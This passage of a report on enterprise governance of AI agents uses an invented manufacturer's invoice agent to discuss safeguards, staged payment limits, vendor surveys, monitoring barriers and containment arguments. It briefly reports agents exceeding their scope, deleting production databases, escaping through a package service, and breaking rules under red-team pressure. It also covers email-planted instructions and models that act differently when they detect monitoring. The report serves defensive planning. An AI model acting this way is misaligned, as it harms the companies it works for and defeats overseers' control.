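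These duties could also reach companies through security standards. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose questionnaires many companies use to check cloud suppliers, drafted an annex on catastrophic risk from agents. The draft is not binding, but if the final version is added to those questionnaires, the manufacturer's software vendors may have to answer questions about these risks before the manufacturer raises them itself.

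### What a deployer can use as a trigger

A manufacturer that deploys AI needs to know when its own safeguards may have become too weak. It cannot test whether a model would help someone build a weapon or automate AI research, and it has little need to. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is a useful guide because it depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much sensitive access the system has, both of which the manufacturer can observe. Five events are practical triggers for checking the safeguards.

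**A new model version.** Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment when a later version has meaningfully better capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for safety. A deployer rarely knows beforehand whether a new version has such capabilities, so it should check every new version, starting with a small test. The manufacturer could run the new version on 300 old invoices, including some forgeries and some that no agent could process honestly, and review both the agent's accuracy and what it tried to do. This is possible only if the provider lets customers stay on the old version for a few weeks.

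**Longer unattended work.** The figure to record is the longest time the agent works before a person checks any result. This time can grow without anyone deciding to extend it. For example, if a clerk who used to check every afternoon starts checking only on Fridays, the amount the agent could misspend between checks grows fivefold.

A new tool or credential should prompt a review of everything the agent can do with all its tools and credentials combined. For example, an agent that reads outside email and pays from a fixed list can lose money by acting on an instruction planted in an email, although neither ability could cause that loss alone.

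A provider's **system card** describes a model's abilities, tests and known faults. Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months, though it may redact sensitive parts. The manufacturer should look for any threshold the model has newly reached and any test in which it exceeded its instructions.

When an incident happens at another company, the manufacturer should check what it has in common with that company, which could be a model, a harness, a connector or only a habit. After the PocketOS deletion, every company with coding agents should have checked whether its test credentials also gave access to live systems, whichever model it used.

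A trigger also needs a default that applies until the review is finished. Otherwise a busy company will record the event and carry on. The simplest default is for the agent to return to writing drafts until a named person completes the check. This gives the finance department a reason to finish quickly, but it may also tempt people not to report the trigger, so software should detect version changes and new credentials automatically.

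### What provider tests can reveal

According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A policy based only on capability thresholds might have allowed the release, because the reported fault was in the model's behaviour rather than its capability.

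A deployer would struggle to find this fault alone. Suppose a model exceeds its scope in one task in 2,000. A manufacturer that tries it on 100 invoices has about a 5% chance of seeing this even once (1 − 0.9995^100 ≈ 0.049), while a provider that runs 10,000 comparable tasks has a chance of more than 99%. At 100 invoices a day, the manufacturer could expect its first breach after about 20 working days, by which time it would probably have stopped watching closely.

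Provider tests also have limits. OpenAI does not know that the manufacturer's vendor list has an editable field for bank details. Customers learned from a newspaper why OpenAI had held the model back. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a careful customer would have asked how it performed on the tests its predecessor had failed, and how many test runs the answer was based on.

### An illustration: the invoice agent in three stages

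The plan below is only an illustration, with amounts chosen to suit the invented manufacturer. At the first stage, a person approves each payment. At the second, the agent works for days without anyone checking it. At the third, the agent is better at the work than its reviewers. A payment is "unconfirmed" until the warehouse confirms the delivery.

| | Supervised steps | Days of unattended work | Skill beyond its reviewers |
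|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads invoices and orders; writes drafts; cannot reach the bank | Can also pay suppliers on a list it cannot edit | Reads only what each task needs; sends requests to fixed software, which alone holds the bank credential |
| Payment limit | €5,000 per invoice and €40,000 a day, each payment released by a clerk | €5,000 per invoice, €40,000 a day, €100,000 unconfirmed | €5,000 per invoice, €20,000 a day, €50,000 unconfirmed |
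| Delay before release | None after approval | One working day | Two working days |
| Monitoring | The clerk sees every draft; software logs every step | An automatic monitor can pause the agent at any hour; weekly comparison with bank records | A second monitor uses another developer's model; daily comparison with bank and warehouse records |
| Approver | Clerk; finance manager above €5,000 | Clerk beyond the daily limit; finance manager above €5,000 | Clerk beyond the daily limit; finance manager and treasurer together above €5,000 |
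| Stop test | Before first use, then every three months | Every month, sometimes at night | Every month and before each new model version, with all connected agents, led by someone outside finance |

The payment limits fall at the third stage, even though the agent has become better at its job, because a mistake or a deception is now more likely to get past the people who approve payments. Suppose the agent pays only fraudsters from Monday to Wednesday and someone notices on Wednesday evening. At the second stage, it would have ordered €100,000 in payments. The €80,000 from Monday and Tuesday would have left the bank, but the company could still cancel Wednesday's €20,000. At the third stage, the agent would have ordered €50,000, and only Monday's €20,000 would have left.

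These protections add work and delay. If the average payment is €400, halving the daily limit sends 50 more payments a day to clerks, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. The longer delay may also lose some early-payment discounts. A finance director could reasonably ask why the company should buy a highly capable agent and then restrict it more than a less capable one. One answer is to use its skill on tasks where clerks can check the results quickly. If the agent claims that a supplier billed twice in March, a clerk can look up both invoices in a minute, even if finding them took a complex search.

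The company also has to recognise when the agent has reached the third stage. It cannot easily measure the agent's skill, but it can test the people who review the agent's work. Once a quarter, someone outside the finance department could take 20 of the agent's payment plans, plant a serious error in ten of them, and ask the finance manager to find those ten. If she finds four of them and wrongly rejects four of the sound plans, her review is no better than guessing, and the agent has reached the third stage for this kind of work, whatever its benchmark scores. A good result is weaker evidence that the agent has not reached that stage, because planted errors are probably easier to spot than those of a highly capable agent.

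The same agent can be at different stages for different tasks. Clerks may still be able to check whether an invoice matches an order long after the company has lost the ability to judge a plan to reschedule 400 suppliers. The manufacturer should therefore assign a stage to each task and adjust the default response to a trigger to suit the task. Returning to drafts works well for invoice matching but offers little protection when no reviewer can judge the plan. For supplier rescheduling, the company should go back to the previous model or keep the existing payment dates until it has finished the review.

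## Current practice compared with what AGI-level systems would require

A company can sort its agents into stages only if it knows which agents it has, and many companies don't. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and 82% said their organisations had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year. Surveys like this are the main evidence of what companies do now, but firms that sell products to fix such problems paid for most of them.

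### What companies report

In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half were highly confident and had also found an agent they didn't know about. Some of the 18% that found none may be worse off, because they may not have looked.

Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent that nobody retires keeps its credentials, so if the manufacturer's clerk changes jobs, the agent on her old laptop may still be able to open the invoice mailbox a year later.

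In the same survey, 38% of organisations said that an action outside an agent's scope needs a person's approval, and only 11% said their system blocks it automatically. In 24%, the system logs the action, which would not have prevented the loss of the PocketOS database.

Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. People who answer an online survey about agent security are probably not a random sample. If they were, the 82% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The Alliance also reports that 65% of organisations had an agent-related incident in the past year and that no respondent said there was no material business impact, so respondents may have counted only incidents that harmed the business.

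Aembit, which sells access management, sponsored a second Alliance survey, also from January 2026, with 228 respondents. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organisations run agents under shared accounts, 31% let them act under a person's identity, and 36% give them identities of their own. The figures overlap because many organisations do several of these. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* adds that 68% cannot clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, and that 74% say agents often receive more access than they need.

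The same body ran both surveys, and both sponsors sell identity controls, so the surveys' agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don't follow the same rules* (2026) summarises another Alliance report, which found that companies' lists of agents were scattered across several systems and that companies often could not determine what an agent had done or who had asked for it.

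Infosys, an Indian IT services company, and the advisory firm HFS Research surveyed 505 decision makers at companies in the Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest listed companies. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that only 16% said their security could readily handle threats specific to agents. HFS Research (2025) had already shown this figure on a conference slide. The same slide showed that 32% thought they could stretch their existing frameworks to cover agents, and 29% said they had adaptable controls. An executive who believes ordinary security is enough might well have chosen one of those two answers, so the 16% figure doesn't mean that the other 84% have nothing in place.

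Infosys presents the research alongside an offer to help companies assess their AI maturity and redesign how they operate, so it benefits if readers feel unprepared. But some of the results are less alarming. Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) report in *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* that 60% of the companies use even their most advanced agents only for simple, rules-based work. One of their examples is an agent that processes an invoice and routes it for approval, much as Microsoft's Payables Agent does. Only 7% have agents that coordinate with people or other agents on their own. This limited use may partly explain why loose permissions have not done more damage.

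The third vendor survey comes from WanAware, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that nine in ten IT leaders surveyed said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure such an agent's impact within minutes. The article gives neither the sample size nor the date, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap is still plausible, because a company can switch off the invoice agent in seconds but need days to find every payment it got wrong.

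### What vendors document

The best independent evidence on current practice is about products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, 13 of them enterprise platforms, as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers, most of them at universities, recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents and asked the developers for corrections. They did not test the agents.

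The researchers found no public information for 69 of 104 safety-related fields (66%) on the enterprise platforms, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms had documented guardrails that customers could set up, but no documented sandbox or other containment. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents overall.

The study found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four agents that can run autonomously had no documented way to be stopped, and three of those were enterprise products: HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

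A control may exist even if the public documents don't mention it. Vendors may give business customers details under contract that researchers can't see, and the cut-off date excludes most of the Microsoft products that came out in 2026. But a buyer who has only the public documents can't tell whether a product has an undocumented way to stop an agent or no way at all. The manufacturer should ask for a demonstration in which the vendor stops one agent while the others keep working.

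Nearly all the indexed agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A company that buys its invoice agent from one vendor and its supervising agent from another may therefore have the same model in both, with the same blind spots. The company has to ask which model each product uses, and ask again after updates, because vendors may change the model.

Staufer and colleagues also observe that a platform's developer cannot foresee every use and that the customer cannot inspect the model. At HubSpot, for example, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A customer who reads only about the default could believe a person sees every action.

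### Barriers that a purchase does not remove

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026, examines why AI systems are hard to monitor once they are in use. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before the Replit deletion and well before most of the products in this field were released. Several of the problems the report describes would remain whatever products a company bought.

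A buyer first has to judge the monitoring product without any trusted standards. One participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Monitoring also depends heavily on how the system is used, so someone in the finance department has to supply information about the company's suppliers that the vendor cannot know, and keep it current.

Participants also found it unclear what to do once a monitor reports an anomaly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), based on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, helps explain why. It argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Software can supply the power and much of the access, but only the company can grant authority and write procedures. In September, OpenAI's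 responders had an alert within minutes but took hours to stop the run.

An overseer's access to logs can be incomplete. For example, a manufacturer's AI agent might use one company's model, another's connector and a third's cloud service, each of which keeps its own logs. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier, and Jenkins and colleagues point out that another party may control the logs an overseer needs. Combining the logs is also difficult because they contain personal data. Some employees also use AI services through their personal accounts, which leaves no record in the company's systems.

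Workshop participants said that some organisations might avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and that few have an incentive to report incidents. The participants also had trouble hiring qualified people. A company with too few experts may monitor whatever is easiest to measure and become overconfident, especially when a new dashboard looks thorough.

Rao and colleagues also cite research on models that behave differently when they detect monitoring. A company can keep its monitors out of an agent's reach, but the agent may still infer that they are there. Buying a second monitor of the same kind would not help much.

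### Present controls beside future needs

The table compares the earlier cases with these findings. The percentages come from the Alliance's two surveys, except the one under recovery, which comes from WanAware.

| Control | Available by late 2026 | Commonly done | What greater capability would demand | Case that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Registries that recognise dozens of agent types | 82% found unknown agents; 21% have a formal process for retiring old ones | No credentials for unregistered agents; automatic expiry | OpenAI's search for unauthorised inference engines |
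| Access | Separate identities, short-lived credentials, containers | 74% say agents often get more access than they need | Access for one task, within limits that the ledger and bank enforce | PocketOS |
| Reversibility | Staging, delayed deletion, separate backups | No figure | A cap on the total harm that nobody could undo | Replit |
| Monitoring | Activity logs, risk signals, AI monitors | 68% cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's | Records the agent can neither read nor change; a monitor built on a different model | Hugging Face |
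| Decision | Approval steps, automatic pauses | 38% ask a person about out-of-scope actions; 11% block them | Block first, then let a person decide | OpenAI's delayed stop |
| Stop | Model gateways, revocable credentials | 49% can disable identities or revoke tokens | One order that also cancels queued work, tested on connected agents | Control Room |
| Recovery | Rollbacks, official checklists | 26% expect to measure impact within minutes | A search for everything the agent stored or passed on | OpenAI's restart after the July outage |
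| Notification | Voluntary government practices | No figure | A contact on duty at all hours; a warning before the investigation ends | Services Australia |

In most rows, companies could do considerably more with tools already on sale. Improving inventory, access and stopping depends mainly on effort. Monitoring and decisions are harder, because a company could buy everything in the second column and still have reviewers who cannot judge what they see. These surveys do not show common practice for reversibility and notification, but a company could measure its own in an afternoon by restoring a backup and sending a test warning to its security address.

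The main problem the cases share is a written limit that no control enforced, as at Replit, at PocketOS and in Irregular's tests. They also show that early signs, such as those OpenAI had before the Hugging Face breach, are of little use unless someone understands them and can act on them.

These incidents differ in whether ordinary care would have been enough. Narrower credentials would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, and checking the connection would have revealed the open network in Irregular's tests. But the agents that reached Hugging Face got past a boundary that OpenAI had built and tested.

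The evidence also conflicts on whether people or software should decide which actions to allow. Government guidance calls for a person to approve high-stakes actions, but in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. A company can reconcile the two with the rule suggested for Microsoft's Guardian Agents, under which software may tighten limits but only a person may loosen them. Under that rule, however, nobody will review an action that the software wrongly allows.

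A third conflict is over how readily to stop AI systems. OpenAI's September incident supports stopping at once, but the sudden loss of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June is an argument against broad stops.

### Familiar security, properly applied

People who accept this evidence disagree about what it implies, and some security specialists think agents need no new kinds of controls. In September 2026, Global Security Mag collected reactions to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended pacing AI development. Eric Capuano of Black Hills Information Security replied that companies need not wait for governments because "the fixes aren't new". He wants each agent to have its own identity with narrow permissions, a network that denies outside connections by default, and a log that the security team already watches. A person would have to approve actions that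 delete data or move money, and someone would own a kill switch and have tested it.

Capuano argues that security teams have seen contractors and badly configured accounts do what OpenAI's agents did in July, only more slowly. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs adds that an agent can be easier to watch than an employee, whose working day is unpredictable. An agent that processes invoices should touch only invoices, so any other activity stands out clearly.

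Several of the incidents support the case for the familiar measures. The agents at Replit and PocketOS needed no unusual skill to delete a database, and Claude used only basic techniques in the incidents that Anthropic first reported. The surveys also show that many companies have not yet tried these measures, so nobody can say the measures have failed there.

This position depends heavily on the words "properly applied", however. Capuano describes the July breach as an agent with too much access and nobody watching the logs. He is right that nobody was watching, but the agents got out through a package service that had looked harmless. After a breach, it is always possible to say that a proper design would have excluded such a service. The position is informative only if experts can tell whether a design is proper before an agent tries it, and this becomes harder as agents surpass the experts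 at finding flaws.

Capuano would also drop the approval step once the agent has "enough history". For the manufacturer, that history would come from earlier, less capable versions of the model. Ryan McCurdy of the software company Liquibase objects that having a person approve every decision defeats the purpose of having agents. He would instead control which decisions an agent can act on, which is close to the second position.

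### New architecture for models that nobody trusts

Microsoft assumes that no frontier model can be trusted. On this view, familiar measures are inadequate because they check whether an account may perform an action, and an agent can do harm using only permitted actions. Calderone's signal would also miss an invoice agent that paid inflated bills from real suppliers.

Tests of current agents give this view some support. Scale AI, which tests agents for customers, told IT Brew that its testers got a professional services firm's agents to break their rules 68% of the time in a multi-turn task. This result comes from one project and was reported by the company that sold the test, and the testers were trying hard to make the agents fail. Even so, a rule that fails under pressure at anything like that rate cannot be the only safeguard on an agent that could access a bank account.

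Ariel Assaraf, who runs the observability company Coralogix, wants to rethink how unwanted behaviour is prevented and detected, because companies often do not know why an agent did something. Amit Verma of Neuron7.ai told Das and Aryan that some actions could run directly, some need confirmation, and others should never be available to the model. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI prefers several specialised agents to one with full access, to limit the damage from a wrong decision.

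Specialised agents have a drawback that Tickoo does not mention in the article. If the manufacturer replaces one finance agent with eight, it has eight identities to register and retire, and many more messages between agents to check. Companies that cannot list their current agents would probably lose track of some of the new ones.

The advocates also disagree about what to build. JetStream Security, another vendor, examines agents' reasoning and the messages between them for signs that an agent has left its approved role. Assaraf says agents' reasoning has already become harder to decipher. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which evaluates AI for safety, warns that future models may stop reasoning in ordinary language and that the monitors can come under attack. If they are right, a design based on reading an agent's reasoning could be out of date within a few years. Records of what the agent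 did should stay useful for longer, since they show a bank transfer regardless of the reasoning behind it.

For present agents, the first two positions lead to nearly the same list of controls, with least privilege near the top of both. They differ when an agent's permitted actions add up to harm that no reviewer can recognise. Conventional security helps little in that case. The newer designs offer supervising models, which may share the agent's faults, and fixed limits on total damage, which work whether or not anyone understands the agent. The fixed limits are better supported than the supervising models.

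### Limits on capability or pace

The third position is that no deployer can contain a system more capable than its defenders, so somebody has to limit the systems themselves or how fast they improve.

The best argument for limiting capability is that the manufacturer has to find every flaw in its connectors, permissions and procedures, while the agent has to find only one. Ordinary attackers have this advantage too, but they don't work inside the company all day with valid credentials. Rao and colleagues cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that human monitors can keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. Jenkins and colleagues expect that interacting agents may become too numerous for a human analyst to reason about, and suggest that oversight may itself need AI assistance. The company would then rely on one model to judge whether another can be trusted. A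 limit on capability would avoid this, because it doesn't depend on how skilled each deployer is.

Amodei's essay proposed a slower pace for the industry, a more modest idea than a ceiling. A company can also adopt a version by itself. Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering firm QBurst, told Das and Aryan that most enterprises cannot yet justify the most powerful models and should use cheaper, less capable ones. He is probably right for tasks like matching invoices to purchase orders. A less capable model makes more ordinary mistakes, but clerks can usually find them.

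Critics doubt that a general limit would hold or be fair. Jeremiah Fowler, also of Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that voluntary restraint will probably fail because no developer wants to fall behind. Donald McFarlane of Xcape fears that costly rules would protect the largest developers from competition. He would rather regulate how companies use AI than who may build it. These objections show that a general limit would also be difficult, but they don't show that a deployer can contain a superhuman agent.

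A more basic objection is that containment does not depend only on how intelligent the agent is. To exceed the bank's €5,000 limit, even a more capable agent has to find a fault in the software that enforces it or persuade somebody to change it. Whether it could do so depends on the particular bank interface and people involved. Some supporters of the third position have looked for a proof that does not depend on such details.

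### The argument from computability

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) treat a superintelligent machine as a program, R, which takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D will harm anyone.

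The proof that no such test exists relies on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. Turing showed that no general procedure can take any program T with any input I and always determine correctly whether T will halt. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm test would provide exactly such a procedure:

1. Take any program T and input I. Run T in isolation, so that running it harms nobody.
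2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, carries out an action that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Suppose the perfect test exists. Apply it to HaltHarm with the input (T, I).
5. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If the answer is "harmless", T never halts. The test has solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program, which Turing proved impossible. So the perfect test cannot exist.

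Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any other program and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning no program can solve it in every case.

The proof is valid, but very little of it is about intelligence. An ordinary programming language meets its assumption about simulating other programs, and an invoice agent that can write and run scripts already has such a language. The theorem also applies to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people use phones every day without proof that they are safe, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt may be reasonable, but it is based on the machine's abilities, not the theorem, which gives no reason to draw a line at AGI level.

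### What a rule that blocks the unproven would cost

The theorem rules out a test that is right about every program. Containment, as the theorem defines it, needs such a test because the control must stop everything harmful and allow everything else. The impossibility disappears if the control may also block some harmless programs. It could then search for a proof that a program is harmless and block the program if it finds none within ten minutes. This procedure always finishes, and if its proofs are sound, it never allows a harmful program.

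Applied to HaltHarm, the control would allow the program only when it could prove that T runs forever. It would block every case in which T halts. To stay safe, it would also block some harmless programs, in which T never halts but the control finds no proof in time. The control must wrongly block infinitely many harmless programs. If the number were finite, someone could list them as exceptions and obtain the perfect test, which the theorem shows cannot exist.

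A company's fixed limits use the same idea on a smaller scale. The bank interface checks only the amount and payee of each payment, without having to predict everything the invoice agent will do. The check therefore takes a few milliseconds however complicated the agent is. It also guarantees little, since a payment within the limits can still be wrong.

The loss of usefulness depends on the task. Suppose the manufacturer's rule releases a payment only if the invoice matches a purchase order and a warehouse delivery record, and the payee is on the vendor list. Of 100 invoices a day, 70 might pass. Clerks would handle the other 30, which at three minutes each would take an hour and a half, a workload most companies could accept.

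If the agent proposes new payment dates for 400 suppliers, whether the plan is harmless depends on how the suppliers react, and no rule can prove that beforehand. A control that blocks any plan not proven harmless would always block this one, even if it was excellent. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs. It works for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they argue that people would want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, which do not fit such restrictions. They seem right. Nobody could write a strict enough rule for most of the work that would justify buying an AGI-level agent.

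The computability argument therefore does not establish the third position, but the restrictions needed to get around the argument give that position some support. A finance director whose agent sits idle because of a strict rule will want to relax the rule, especially if a competitor already has. The proof search and the bank interface are also software written by people and may contain faults. Computability theory cannot predict how soon a very capable agent would find one.

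The evidence favours each position for different work. Familiar measures are probably enough for a supervised agent that drafts ledger entries, provided the manufacturer applies them. An agent that works unattended for days also needs fixed limits and records that do not depend on its honesty. The manufacturer should keep a highly capable agent away from any task where reviewers cannot judge the result and no cap limits the loss, because it has no safeguard that it can show to be adequate for such a task. The three-stage plan partly follows this reasoning by lowering the payment limits for the most capable agent.

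A company can make these choices only for its own agents. Hugging Face and Services Australia did not choose the models that entered their systems. A manufacturer that runs nothing more powerful than an old invoice agent may still encounter a far more capable agent on its supplier website. Only the developers of such agents, or governments, can limit their capability or pace.
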